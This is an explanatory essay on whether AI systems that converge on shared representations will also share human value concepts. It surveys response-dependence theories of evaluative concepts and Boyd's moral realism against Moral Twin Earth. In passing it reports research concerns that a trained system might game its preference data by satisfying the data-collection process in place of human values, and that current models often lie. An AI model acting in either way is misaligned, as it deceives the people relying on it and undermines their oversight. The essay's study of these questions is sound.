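# Response-dependent evaluative concepts and the limits of convergence arguments

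## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Neural networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, often come to represent objects in similar ways. Some researchers infer that capable AI systems will also come to share human concepts of value, such as "good" or "cruel". But according to an old idea in philosophy, what counts as cruel depends partly on how people react, much as what counts as red depends partly on how things look to people. If that is right, the inference is weaker, because a system could know a great deal about objects and actions without knowing which actions are cruel.

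The concepts "electron", "red" and "cruel" show where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a learner, perhaps a machine or an alien scientist, has excellent instruments and plenty of time but has never met a human being and has no human writing or photographs. What could it find out about each?

A learner could discover electrons. They all have the same charge and mass, and anyone who studies electricity or chemistry for long enough encounters them. The learner's word for them would apply to the same things as ours.

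Red is harder to learn, even though the learner could measure how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength far more exactly than a human eye can. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same red to a person, because the human eye has only three types of colour receptor. The learner would have no reason to group those surfaces together until it knew something about human eyes.

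It is not even clear how far the learner would get with "cruel." It might watch animals hurt one another and, if it understood pain, list the actions that cause it. People call only some of those actions cruel. A dentist causes pain without cruelty, a child who pulls the wings off a fly is cruel, and the case of a cat with a mouse is arguable. Perhaps close attention to suffering and intention would lead the learner to draw the same line people do. Or perhaps the line depends on human reactions, and a learner without access to them could not find it.

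### The basic terms

"Electron" names a **natural kind**, a grouping that exists independently of our interests and supports prediction and explanation. Gold is another example. Anyone who knows that a lump is gold can predict its density and melting point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100", a grouping based on someone's budget. A shared property is not enough to make a natural kind. White things, for example, do not form one (John Stuart Mill's example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, 2008). Some philosophers loosen the definition and treat kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together. Others, the conventionalists, deny that nature favours any classification, including those of science, so an argument that assumes it does will not persuade them.

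A **secondary quality**, such as colour, taste or smell, is understood as a power of things to produce experiences in perceivers. The phrase is John Locke's, from the seventeenth century. Red is the standard example. Squareness, by contrast, is a primary quality, since a square tile is square whether or not anyone looks at it. Locke's powers belong to the objects, so a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to a person who took it out.

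More generally, a **response-dependent concept** is one whose correct application depends, at least in part, on how certain subjects would respond in certain conditions. "Disgusting" is a good example. Philosophers usually write the dependence as an "if and only if" statement, called the basic equation, that links the concept to the response. A concept of this sort can still pick out something real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, on which the concept of red "hooks on to" whichever property evokes red sensations in normal observers. So the alien learner might have that property in its catalogue of surfaces and still not know that it is the one people call red.

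An **evaluative concept** is one that people use to judge things good or bad in some respect. Evaluative concepts include moral ones, such as "unjust", and non-moral ones, such as "delicious". Some, such as "good", convey almost nothing else about the thing. A **thick concept** is an evaluative concept with substantial descriptive content. Calling an action selfish criticises it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, the agent must also have put herself ahead of others to some degree. "Cruel" works in the same way. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, held that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action, since applying one often gives someone a reason to do something.

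"Evaluative" and "response-dependent" mean different things. "Red" is response-dependent on most accounts, but calling a tomato red does not evaluate it. "Disgusting" is plausibly both. Hardly anyone doubts that "cruel" is evaluative, but the claim that it is response-dependent is a philosophical thesis that needs an argument. David Hume supplied an early version when he wrote that vice and virtue "may be compared to sounds, colours, heat and cold", a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* sets beside Locke's.

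### Representations, and how to compare them

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its **representation** of the input. Inputs that the network treats as alike usually get lists that lie close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measure closeness with the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

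Comparing two networks is awkward because they may have different numbers of units, and the seventeenth unit of one need not correspond to the seventeenth unit of the other. Neuroscientists met the same problem when comparing one brain with another, or a brain with a computer model. *Representational geometry* describes their solution, which is to compute how different the items in each pair are within each system, then correlate the two sets of differences, rather than compare the activity directly.

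A cat, a kitten and a truck make three pairs. Suppose one network has learned from photographs, another has learned from text, and a third, deliberately silly system counts only the letters in each word. The figures for the two networks are invented.

| Pair | Photograph network | Text network | Letter counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and kitten | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| cat and truck | 8 | 1.1 | 2 |
| kitten and truck | 9 | 1.3 | 1 |

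The two networks use different scales, but they put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between their columns is 1. The letter counter puts the pairs in the reverse order, so its correlation with either network is −1. In their own experiments, Huh and colleagues instead find each item's nearest neighbours in two systems and count how many the two lists share. The cat's nearest neighbour is the kitten in both networks and the truck in the letter counter, so by this measure too the networks agree with each other but not with the letter counter. When separately trained systems agree in this way over many items, this is called **representational convergence**.

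People tend to find kittens cute, but the table doesn't include this. A real network's representations are much richer and may well contain features that go with cuteness, such as a round head and large eyes. A researcher can then fit a **readout**, a simple function that predicts something else from the representations, in this case how cute people will find an animal. But fitting the readout requires people's ratings of cuteness, which are human responses. One difficulty in the experiments is establishing how much the readout's predictions depend on the representations and how much on the ratings.

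### The convergence argument and the objection

The inference from shared representations to shared values has no official statement, but it draws on two sources. One is the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The other is the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Wentworth calls a concept a **natural abstraction** if it is a summary that many different learners would arrive at because of the nature of the system they are studying. His example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is "tree". The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, so a learner with limited capacity does well to drop those details and keep the summary.

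The **convergence argument** then goes like this.

1. Separately trained systems come to encode the same items with similar patterns of similarity, and more so as they become more capable. (Experiments on neural networks test this premise.)
2. They do so because the world itself favours certain groupings, which any capable learner will find. (Arguments about what agreement proves bear on this, since systems can also agree because they share training data or design.)
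3. Human beings learned from the same world, so many human concepts mark those groupings too. (Studies of people test it, including people who lack one of the senses.)
4. Human concepts of value are among the concepts that do so. (Conceptual analysis bears on this, and so does the proposal that moral words name natural kinds.)
5. Therefore capable AI systems will come to share human concepts, including concepts of value.

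The objection has premises of its own.

1. Facts about objects alone do not settle what a response-dependent concept applies to. Facts about how the relevant subjects respond are needed as well. (Thought experiments about outsiders who try to learn a community's concepts test this, as do network experiments on colour, smell and beauty.)
2. Human concepts of value are response-dependent, and the responses that matter are human ones. (Conceptual analysis tests the first half. Studies of emotion and of shared norms test whether people's responses are uniform enough to fix a concept.)
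3. Representational convergence is agreement about objects. (Arguments about what agreement proves bear on this too, because the photographs and sentences in a training set already carry traces of the people who made them.)
4. Therefore representational convergence does not show that AI systems will share human concepts of value. A system will learn those concepts only by learning how people respond. (Observations of language models, which learn from enormous quantities of recorded human response, show how far such learning goes.)

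The two arguments differ on whether value concepts are like "tree" or like "disgusting". Even if the objection is right, a system might learn human values very well, provided that its data include people. Wentworth's argument also depends on the system learning about people. He claims that "human" is a natural abstraction, that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and that a system good at predicting the world will therefore need some summary of what humans value.

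Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, made a point close to the objection in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected much larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, including human values. His example was "easy to understand", a concept that an AI with no such thing as effort might not have at all.

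### Representing, applying and acting

People who say that an AI system "has learned human values" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the system **represents** what humans value, so that something in its internal numbers tracks it. This claim has a weak form and a strong one. Wentworth illustrates the weak form with an imagined simulation of every molecule in some group of people. The simulation contains everything about their values, since it predicts whatever they will do, yet nobody could point to the part that constitutes the values. The strong form is that the values have a simple embedding, such as a particular direction in the network's space of representations, which a researcher could find and use.

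A second meaning is that the system **applies** the concept to new cases as humans do. A readout may predict people's ratings of cruelty well for the sort of story it was fitted on but fail to predict them for an unfamiliar one, such as a story about someone who deletes a simulated pet that a child has grown fond of. To share the concept in this sense, a system must also agree with people about such cases, or at least be unsure where people are unsure.

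The remaining possibility is that the system **acts** on the concept, so that an action's cruelty counts against choosing it. In humans, the other two can be present without this one. A skilled bully, for example, knows exactly what his victim will find cruel, even in new cases, and uses that knowledge to hurt him.

Research on representations does not close these gaps by itself. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) distinguishes between aligning a system's values with those of humans and aligning its representations with those of humans, and studies only the latter. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists as an open problem whether more similar representations would make behaviour more similar.

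Wentworth gave separate odds for a system representing human values and for its pursuing them. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Supposing that they did, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that further training on data about what people want would produce a system that pursues those values. Such data are always a proxy for the values themselves. A system might fit the data by using its model of human values, as hoped, or it might model the process that collected the data and learn to satisfy that process instead. In a later comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he conceded that "easy to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, but he would not expect an AI to use it internally as a human does.

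### What hangs on it for optimism about AI

Wentworth wrote in 2024 that if natural abstraction fails badly, a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him. His worry is that people could not reliably express any instruction or goal in the concepts that an AI system uses. If natural abstraction mostly holds, most human concepts translate, and the technical approaches to alignment are available again. He gave Yudkowsky roughly a 10 to 20% chance of being right about this.

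By 2026 some people thought the question about values in particular had an encouraging answer. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models had grasped what it means to be good. He thought the most efficient way for a system to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had once believed. He was talking mainly about representing and applying the concept. When his interlocutor objected that the models often lie, davidad agreed and said that they do not yet embody the concept robustly. The interlocutor thought that no human or machine has found a natural abstraction of good, and that finding one ought to help settle such matters as which constitutions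 are strictly better than others.

Optimism like davidad's assumes that the system will acquire human concepts of value as a by-product of becoming capable. If the objection is sound, whether that happens depends on what the system learns about people. A developer could then add any number of photographs of cats and trucks to the training data without bringing the system closer to knowing what people find cruel, except to the extent that the photographs also show what people chose to look at.

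## What it means for a concept to depend on human responses

In 1728 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson applied Locke's idea of secondary qualities to morals. He wrote that some of our ideas are only perceptions in the mind and resemble nothing outside it, and he counted moral approval among them, along with colours, smells, pleasure and pain. Hume later compared vice and virtue to sounds in nearly the same words.

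Their wording leaves it unclear where they thought virtue was. Perhaps it exists only in the mind of whoever approves, and people project it onto a generous act much as they see faces in clouds. Locke, though, had placed colour in the objects, and Hume sometimes treated virtue the same way, equating it with "the power of producing love or pride". If that is right, a generous act has a power that a selfish act lacks, even when nobody hears of the act. But an alien learner could detect the power only by trying acts out on people, or by knowing people well enough to predict their reactions.

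### The basic equation

Most modern theories treat value as a power but differ over what it is a power to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives their common form, the basic equation: x is M if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in circumstances C. M is the concept, and a theorist has to fill in S, R and C. For "disgusting", the subjects might be ordinary people, the response revulsion, and the circumstances ones in which a person is neither ill nor starving and can taste or smell the thing properly. Most ways of filling in S, R and C are absurd. The encyclopedia's example is a theory on which an action is wrong if and only if J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, would snicker at it first thing in the morning.

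The equation must also hold necessarily, or people must be able to know it just by reflecting on the concept. A chance match between cruel acts and disapproved acts would not be enough.

A theorist can make the equation trivially true of anything. A shape is circular if and only if perfect trackers of circularity, in perfect conditions for tracking it, would believe that it is circular. This does not make circles depend on anyone's beliefs, because the right-hand side already assumes that there are facts about which shapes are circular. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a similar example with squares. He defines a perfect square-detector as a being that perceives as square all and only square things, which gives squareness a "response-dependent" account too. So a theorist cannot specify the subjects and circumstances as "whatever it takes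 to get it right". One remedy Vallentyne suggests is to allow only beings that actually exist, or only actual human beings.

A true "if and only if" claim does not show which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the act pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. Response-dependence theorists take Euthyphro's side, with human responses in place of the gods' love. Two parties can agree about which acts are cruel and still disagree about what makes them cruel, so a perfect match between a machine's list of cruel acts and a human list would not show whether cruelty depends on human responses.

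### Desires and emotions: Lewis and Prinz

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value, moral or otherwise, as anything we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis saw that this leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. By valuing he meant desiring to desire. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. In theories of this kind, ideal conditions usually include full knowledge and a vivid imaginative grasp of the thing, so a person's first reaction to a bare description doesn't settle whether it is a value.

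Jesse Prinz takes the relevant responses to be emotions. Immoral acts seemed to him to have little in common. He called lying, hoarding, polluting and vandalising a "hodgepodge" and asked what unites them apart from the fact that we frown on them all.

In *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (2003), Jeremy Randel Koons argues that emotions cannot be the responses that define moral concepts. He describes a Tibetan monk who survived an attack in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk expressed deep sadness about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger, disgust or bitterness at the same act, depending on their temperament, mood and relation to the victims. Koons considers all of these responses appropriate. If a response-dependent account defines wrongness in terms of anger, then the monk has made a mistake about the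 killings, which is hard to believe.

A theorist might define "wrong" by listing all the emotions that wrongdoing can merit and joining them with "or". Koons replies that people also feel anger, properly, at incompetence, so the definition would include things that are not immoral. Thick concepts such as "cruel" are even harder to define by emotions, because there are probably more of them than there are emotions. Anger suits both murder and cruelty, and it would be odd if hypocrisy, theft and disloyalty each had its own emotion.

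Defenders answer that disapproval is a range of feelings that varies with the context, rather than a single feeling, and Prinz describes some of the variation. People feel disgust when others violate what they see as the natural order, and shame when they violate it themselves. This deals well enough with the monk, whose sorrow can belong to the range. It deals less well with anger at an incompetent plumber, because defenders still have to explain why that anger is not moral disapproval, and it would be circular to answer that the plumber did nothing wrong.

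Whichever side is right, a learner could not identify wrong acts from a film archive of human faces alone, even if it could name every emotion shown. It would also need to know what each person was angry about, and why.

### Judgements: Wright's four conditions

The British philosopher Crispin Wright takes the relevant response to be a judgement, because many feelings already involve concepts. Someone with no concept of the funny cannot be amused, he argued, so that concept cannot be built up from amusement. Lewis objected that if valuing were merely believing something, nothing in the concept itself would explain why valuing is a favourable attitude.

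Wright also noticed a flaw in the equation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a chameleon. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. An observer has to turn on the light to judge its colour, and the chameleon then turns green. Since nobody in good conditions would judge it red, the equation wrongly implies that it was not red in the dark. Wright's solution is to put the conditions first, so that the equation says that if good conditions obtain, then x is red if and only if a suitable observer judges that it is. The revised equation covers only cases in which the light is already on.

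The revised equation is true of many concepts, including some that do not depend on human responses. Wright set four conditions to identify the ones that do.

1. Anyone who has the concept can know by reflection alone that the equation is true.
2. The good conditions have real content, and do not amount to "whatever it takes".
3. The good conditions do not presuppose any facts about which things have the quality.
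4. The best explanation of why the equation meets the other three conditions is that good judgements determine the facts, and do not merely detect them.

The concept of red passes this test because we can check whether the observer has normal sight, is paying attention and is viewing the object in the light of a cloudy summer noon, all without knowing the object's colour.

Shape fails the test for response-dependence. To judge that something is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides, so the viewing conditions must require that it keep the same shape meanwhile, which already presupposes facts about its shape. Several observers could avoid this problem by looking at once, but a worse difficulty is that measurement with a ruler overrides visual judgment, and people learned from experience that the two generally agree. Pain meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth,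 because people are reliable about their own pain by feeling it, and judging that one is in pain does not bring the pain about.

Wright then applied the test to the moral judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge would examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, attend to everything relevant, and make no mistakes of fact or logic. These requirements are much like needing good light to judge colour. But the judge must also be morally suitable, because a callous person could meet them all and still see nothing wrong with the remark. A theorist must already rely on moral facts to specify who is morally suitable, which violates the test's second and third conditions. Wright concluded in 1988 that moral qualities are not secondary qualities.

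He did not think moral values are like shape either. A thing's shape is connected with its size, position and motion, and evolution can explain why human eyes are good at detecting it. He saw no sign of a comparable explanation of how people detect moral value.

Wright's argument therefore counts against the objection to convergence as it stands, because the objection assumes that concepts of value are response-dependent. But it gives little support to the argument for convergence. Inferring shared values from shared representations requires cruelty to be like shape, which learners can come to know in several independent ways, and Wright denies that it is. A learner with a complete record of everyone's moral judgements would still have to decide whose judgements to trust, which is itself a moral question.

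### Responses that an act merits: McDowell and Wiggins

John McDowell and David Wiggins keep the comparison with colour but openly use moral language in their analysis. In a 1985 paper, McDowell defined secondary qualities much as Locke had, but he changed the definition for values. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, summarises the changed view as the claim that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. A joke about a colleague may make everyone in the room laugh without meriting laughter. Their laughter is a fact about them, whereas a merited response is, in the words of *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism*, an instance of things being "as they rationally ought to be".

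The change was partly an answer to J. L. Mackie, who found objective values too strange to believe in because they would need to have "to-be-pursuedness" built into them. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), McDowell explains that what is to-be-pursued is what should be pursued, so values are linked to motivation through reasons. López de Sa had objected in *Values vs. secondary qualities* (2006) that the comparison of values with colours has two interpretations, one that vindicates realism about values but fails to answer Mackie, and another that answers him but puts the realism in doubt.

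For Wiggins, a thing is good if and only if it calls forth, or makes appropriate, a certain sentiment of approval, given the range of propensities that people actually have. Nobody could learn the concept of goodness from this equation, since "makes appropriate" is itself evaluative, but Wiggins meant it to show how the concept and the sentiment involve each other. His version also makes sense of moral disagreement. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, and a follower of Kant, who judges them by principles of duty, can both understand the word "wrong" and still disagree about whether lying to spare someone's feelings is wrong. On Wiggins's view, they are arguing about whether the lie merits disapproval. If "wrong" simply meant "fails to maximise happiness", the Kantian would have misunderstood the word.

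Koons exempts theories of this kind from his charge of relativism, though not from his complaint about the number of emotions. He points out that slavery always merited outrage, even if there was a time when most people could not feel it. Someone who hopes to teach the concept to a machine therefore can't settle whether something merited outrage by counting how many people felt it in a given century, and the count may not even be a good approximation.

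### If our feelings changed

Most people will accept that brownies would not be sweet if human taste were different. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* contains a series of similar claims. If nobody were disposed to fear lions, lions would not be frightening. If the conventions were different, driving through a red light would not be wrong. But people balk at the claim that if our moral sentiments were substantially different, it might not be wrong to torture people for pleasure, even though "might" makes the claim about as weak as it can be. Children seem to draw a similar line. The philosopher Neil Levy cites studies in which they accepted that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but insisted that hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher permits.

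Simon Blackburn objected to McDowell's comparison of value with colour. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, he wrote, that would only show that "everybody has deteriorated". Lewis raised the same difficulty for his own view, noting that people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else".

All this rests on intuitions about imaginary cases, and the contrast with taste is not entirely clear, since some people will say that brownies would still be sweet because they contain sugar. Still, any theory that ties wrongness to whatever feelings people happen to have faces a problem. Vallentyne gives the example of a theory on which an act's wrongness depends on how the agent's own society would respond to it. On that theory, torture for fun is permissible in a society that approves of it. The problem is less serious for McDowell and Wiggins,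 because torture would not merit approval even from people who enjoyed it.

Another reply is to fix the equation to the responses that human beings actually have, which philosophers call **rigidification**. Peter Railton did this for colour by defining a red thing as one that gives the impression of redness to normal humans "as they actually are". Suppose aliens tampered with everyone's eyes overnight, so that grass looked the way tomatoes used to look. On Railton's definition grass would still be green, because the definition refers to eyes as they were before the tampering. Wrongness can be defined in the same way. Whether torture is wrong in an imaginary world of cheerful torturers then depends on how actual human beings respond to what happens there, not on whether the torturers approve.

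Vallentyne thinks this reply turns the theory into a form of objectivism, which its supporters don't notice. He compares the rigidified theory with a definition of water as the stuff that has the same chemical structure as the clear liquid that actually fills our rivers. The definition uses rivers to identify H2O, but H2O has no essential connection with rivers, and in a different world something else might flow in them. Similarly, a rigidified theory uses human disapproval to identify some feature of actions, and wrongness is that feature. His argument depends on a broad notion of a feature, on which a long list of unrelated properties joined by "or" counts as a single feature.

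Lewis accepted that one can rigidify, but thought that the trick seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away". Perhaps the worry is roughly that if people had been disposed to value petty sleaze, they could have fixed the word "good" to their own responses, and would then have dismissed ours as confidently as we dismiss theirs.

Koons adds that actual human responses may not agree. Someone committed to animal rights and someone who enjoys a steak could both be fully informed and imaginative and still respond differently to the painless killing of a cow, because their earlier moral beliefs have shaped their feelings. He calls the assumption that responses are free of this influence the myth of the innocent disposition. Vallentyne tolerates some disagreement. If suitable judges divide over some form of affirmative action, he is willing to call it neither permissible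 nor impermissible, provided there are not too many such cases.

### Response-enabled properties

Stephen Yablo calls a property **response-enabled** if people's responses enable them to pick it out but the property itself does not depend on those responses. His example is "oval". A thing in any imaginary world is oval if its shape would strike Yablo as egg-shaped, given the eyesight he actually has. If human vision changed so that eggs looked square, eggs would still be oval, because their shape would be the same.

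*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* applies the distinction to morals. Moral concepts differ from sweetness in how they apply to an imaginary world. To decide whether something there is "sweet", one asks how it tastes to the people in that world. To decide whether something there is "oval" or "wrong", one finds the features that actually set off the human response, then looks for those features in the imaginary world, whatever anyone there feels. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, and it would still hurt the dog if everybody found it amusing. In practice this method comes very close to rigidification, and Vallentyne's conclusion about objectivity fits it well.

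But a property can be objective and still be one that nobody would think to look for. A mathematician of immense ability, who knew how people classify shapes, could state in pure geometry what makes a shape oval, and she could do it without being able to see. Without that knowledge she would have no reason to single out that condition from countless similar ones. (Geometers do define figures called Cassini ovals, but some of them are shapes that ordinary people would not call oval.)

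The property of having either positive charge or upward spin is real, but a physicist would have no use for it. A creature that itched whenever it came near a particle of either sort would find the property important and might have a word for it. On the response-enabled view, wrongness is rather like that property, and our moral feelings are like the itch. Someone without our moral feelings could still work out which acts are wrong if she knew which features matter, and she might even be motivated to avoid those acts. But her grasp of the concept would depend on ours, because she would have to find out what we call wrong before she could tell which features to track.

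The conviction that torture would stay wrong whatever people felt suggests that wrongness does not vary with our feelings. But a learner might still need to study our feelings to find out what is wrong, so the conviction does not support the convergence argument in the way it may seem to.

### Whose responses count

Response-dependent theories need not appeal to specifically human responses, although the objection to convergence assumes they do. In the 1989 symposium where Lewis presented his paper, Michael Smith proposed that an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. One such principle, in Smith's (1989) example, is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable, other things being equal. If such principles are valid, every rational creature that follows them will have the desire. Smith admits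 that if there are no valid principles of this kind, all judgements that an act is right are, strictly speaking, false.

In *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, Campbell (2018) takes the subject whose responses matter to be an imaginary spectator who is properly informed, rational and impartially concerned for the welfare of conscious creatures. The spectator has no psychology beyond what these traits require, so it need not be human.

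| Version | Whose responses count | What a learner without the response must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | "We", under ideal conditions | What people would desire to desire if they knew and vividly imagined the thing |
| Prinz | The people who frown | Which acts arouse the feelings that make up blame, and how those feelings vary with who did what |
| Wright, on colour | Normal observers in ordinary good light | What those observers judge |
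| Wright, on morals | Morally suitable judges, whom nobody can identify in non-moral terms | Who is a suitable judge, itself a moral question |
| McDowell and Wiggins | Appropriate agents; for Wiggins, with the propensities humans actually have | Which responses an act merits, and the reasons that bear on this |
| Smith | Any creature that reasons correctly | Which principles of reason are valid, if any are |
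| Campbell | An imaginary benevolent spectator | What such a spectator would respond to, which requires knowing what is good for conscious creatures |
| Rigidified or response-enabled | Human beings as they actually are | Which features of acts set off the human response; after that, only whether an act has them |

Suppose an AI system watches someone delete the child's simulated pet. On the rigidified version, the deletion is cruel if and only if it would draw a certain response from human beings, as they actually are, in suitable conditions. The deletion is therefore no more or less cruel if the AI feels nothing, is delighted, or is as upset as the child. If its developers had trained it on human reactions, its distress might be evidence of cruelty, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, but only because it would reflect how humans respond. An AI with no feelings could apply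 the concept just as accurately if it had good enough information about people.

Some rigidified theories fix the responses that define a word like "cruel" to those of the speaker's own society. On such a theory, a society of AI systems could use "cruel" for whatever repels AI systems. Its members would then make true statements with the word, but about something other than cruelty. Koons imagines an alien race in this position and wonders whether we should call what they practise "schmorality". People and aliens might seem to be having a moral argument while meaning different things by the same words.

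Smith's theory gives an AI a larger role, because the desires of any system that reasons correctly count. If an AI saw no point in relieving pain, either its reasoning would be faulty or Smith's principle would be in doubt. It is less clear whether McDowell's "appropriate agents" could include a machine. The phrase is evaluative, so anyone who wanted to include or exclude an AI would have to argue about what makes an agent fit to judge.

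Koons rejects this approach, but his own account requires considerable knowledge of human reactions. He thinks that creatures with some benevolence could work out rules against cruelty by reasoning about one another's welfare, and that feelings would help them notice suffering without making anything right or wrong. He also points out that teasing can be harmless to a thick-skinned person but cruel to a sensitive one. A learner that wanted to avoid cruelty would therefore need to know how the person affected reacts, even if onlookers' reactions did not determine whether an act was cruel. An alien that understood suffering might learn a lot about cruelty by studying victims, without ever learning what humans disapprove of.

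A learner might get further still if the features that trigger human disapproval were simple. The comparison with the itch assumes that they are a miscellaneous collection, of no interest to anyone who does not share the feeling. But Vallentyne mentions the possibility that suitable judges would disapprove of an action exactly when it fails to maximise happiness. A learner that studied happiness for its own reasons could discover that property on its own, and would lack only the information that people call it "wrong".

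## Could moral words name natural kinds?

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Richard Boyd, 1988) develops the idea that "good" may name something people could study as they study health, whatever anyone feels about it. If Boyd is right, the convergence argument gains the premise it most needs, that at least one evaluative concept picks out a grouping that exists independently of our responses. He did not claim to prove this, but he wanted to show that moral realism is as credible as the scientific realism that many philosophers accept.

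### Goodness as a property cluster

Some scientific kinds, such as water (H2O), have neat definitions. A biological species is messier, because its members share many features of anatomy and behaviour but few members have all of them. The features keep occurring together chiefly because the members interbreed. Boyd calls a kind whose features are held together in this way a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

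Boyd's other example is "healthy". Some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill, and there may be no further medical fact that settles which they are. He thinks sharpening the boundary would be a mistake, because a sharper one would mark distinctions that make no difference to how bodies work.

He treats goodness in the same way. People have physical and medical needs, and probably also need love and friendship, shared work, some control over their own lives, art and recreation. Which needs belong on the list is an empirical question. The things that satisfy these needs tend to occur together, partly because each, in moderation, supports the others, and partly because of social mechanisms such as mutual respect, political democracy, access to education and rules of courtesy. On this theory, moral goodness is the cluster of goods together with the mechanisms that unify it. An action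 or policy is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or the mechanisms.

The goods can conflict. Boyd compares the moral agent with a car designer, who has to balance economy against performance and comfort but also looks for improvements that allow more of all three. Sometimes nothing settles how to balance the goods, and then a moral question may have no answer, much as there may be no answer to whether two populations have become separate species.

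People learn about the cluster partly by living in different societies. Nobody could have understood what democracy does for people before the first limited democracies existed, and Boyd thinks experience of them helped people see what was wrong with slavery. But his examples also show how much the theory assumes. He says people could explore their need for art only once some classes had the leisure for it, and in many such societies that leisure depended on other people's labour. Boyd admits he relies on optimistic claims about how well human goods fit together, and that pessimism about them makes moral realism less plausible.

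### How the word could attach to the cluster

Boyd also needs to explain why "good" should refer to this cluster rather than something else. On his theory, a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. For "gold", the mechanisms include tests for recognising gold, the handing down of true beliefs about it, and deference to experts. When these mechanisms are in place, the kind **causally regulates** the use of the word.

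A kind can regulate the use of a word even when speakers are badly mistaken about that kind. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time. People who believed that goodness was whatever God willed may likewise have been right about many of the things that are good. Boyd adds that we recognise the moral words of a foreign language by looking for the ones its speakers use to discuss human benefit and harm.

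The divine right of kings looks like a counterexample, because the interests of kings and aristocrats surely regulated how people spoke of it. Boyd replies that the doctrine was useful to kings only because talk of rights had, in other contexts, a real connection with the needs of ordinary people.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tried to show that causal regulation cannot fix the reference of moral words. *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and several related papers set out their argument, which is modeled on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam.

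Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is made of a different chemical, which he called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth assume at first that the word means the same on both planets, but once they analyse the liquid, they report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. If an Earthling says "water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H2O", they do not contradict each other, because they are talking about different liquids.

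Like us, the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to judge actions, people and institutions, and they consider these judgements when deciding what to do. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. Suppose that on Earth the property is maximising happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is keeping to certain duties whatever the consequences.

| | "Water" | "Right" |
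|---|---|---|
| What the planets share | The look, taste and uses of the liquid | The role of the word in judging actions and deciding what to do |
| What differs | H2O on Earth, XYZ on Twin Earth | Happiness regulates the word on Earth, duty on Moral Twin Earth |
| What the causal theory predicts | Two meanings and no disagreement | Two meanings and no disagreement |
| What seems natural to say | Two meanings and no disagreement | One meaning and a real disagreement |

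Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to one person in order to help five others, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. If Boyd's theory of reference were true, the two would be using "right" to refer to different things and would not be disagreeing, like the two people discussing water. Horgan and Timmons think it far more natural to say that the speakers disagree about what is right. They conclude that causal regulation does not determine what "right" refers to.

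The conclusion would be a particular problem for Boyd, because he wanted to show that people from different cultures can argue about a single subject. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* also revives G. E. Moore's argument that "good" cannot be defined as "pleasant", because a competent speaker can always ask whether pleasantness is goodness, but not whether a bachelor is an unmarried man. Boyd's answer to Moore was that he was proposing a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, which a competent speaker could also once have questioned. Horgan and Timmons in effect ask Moore's question again after the discovery. Even when we know which property regulates our word "good", it seems possible to wonder whether the things that have it are good.

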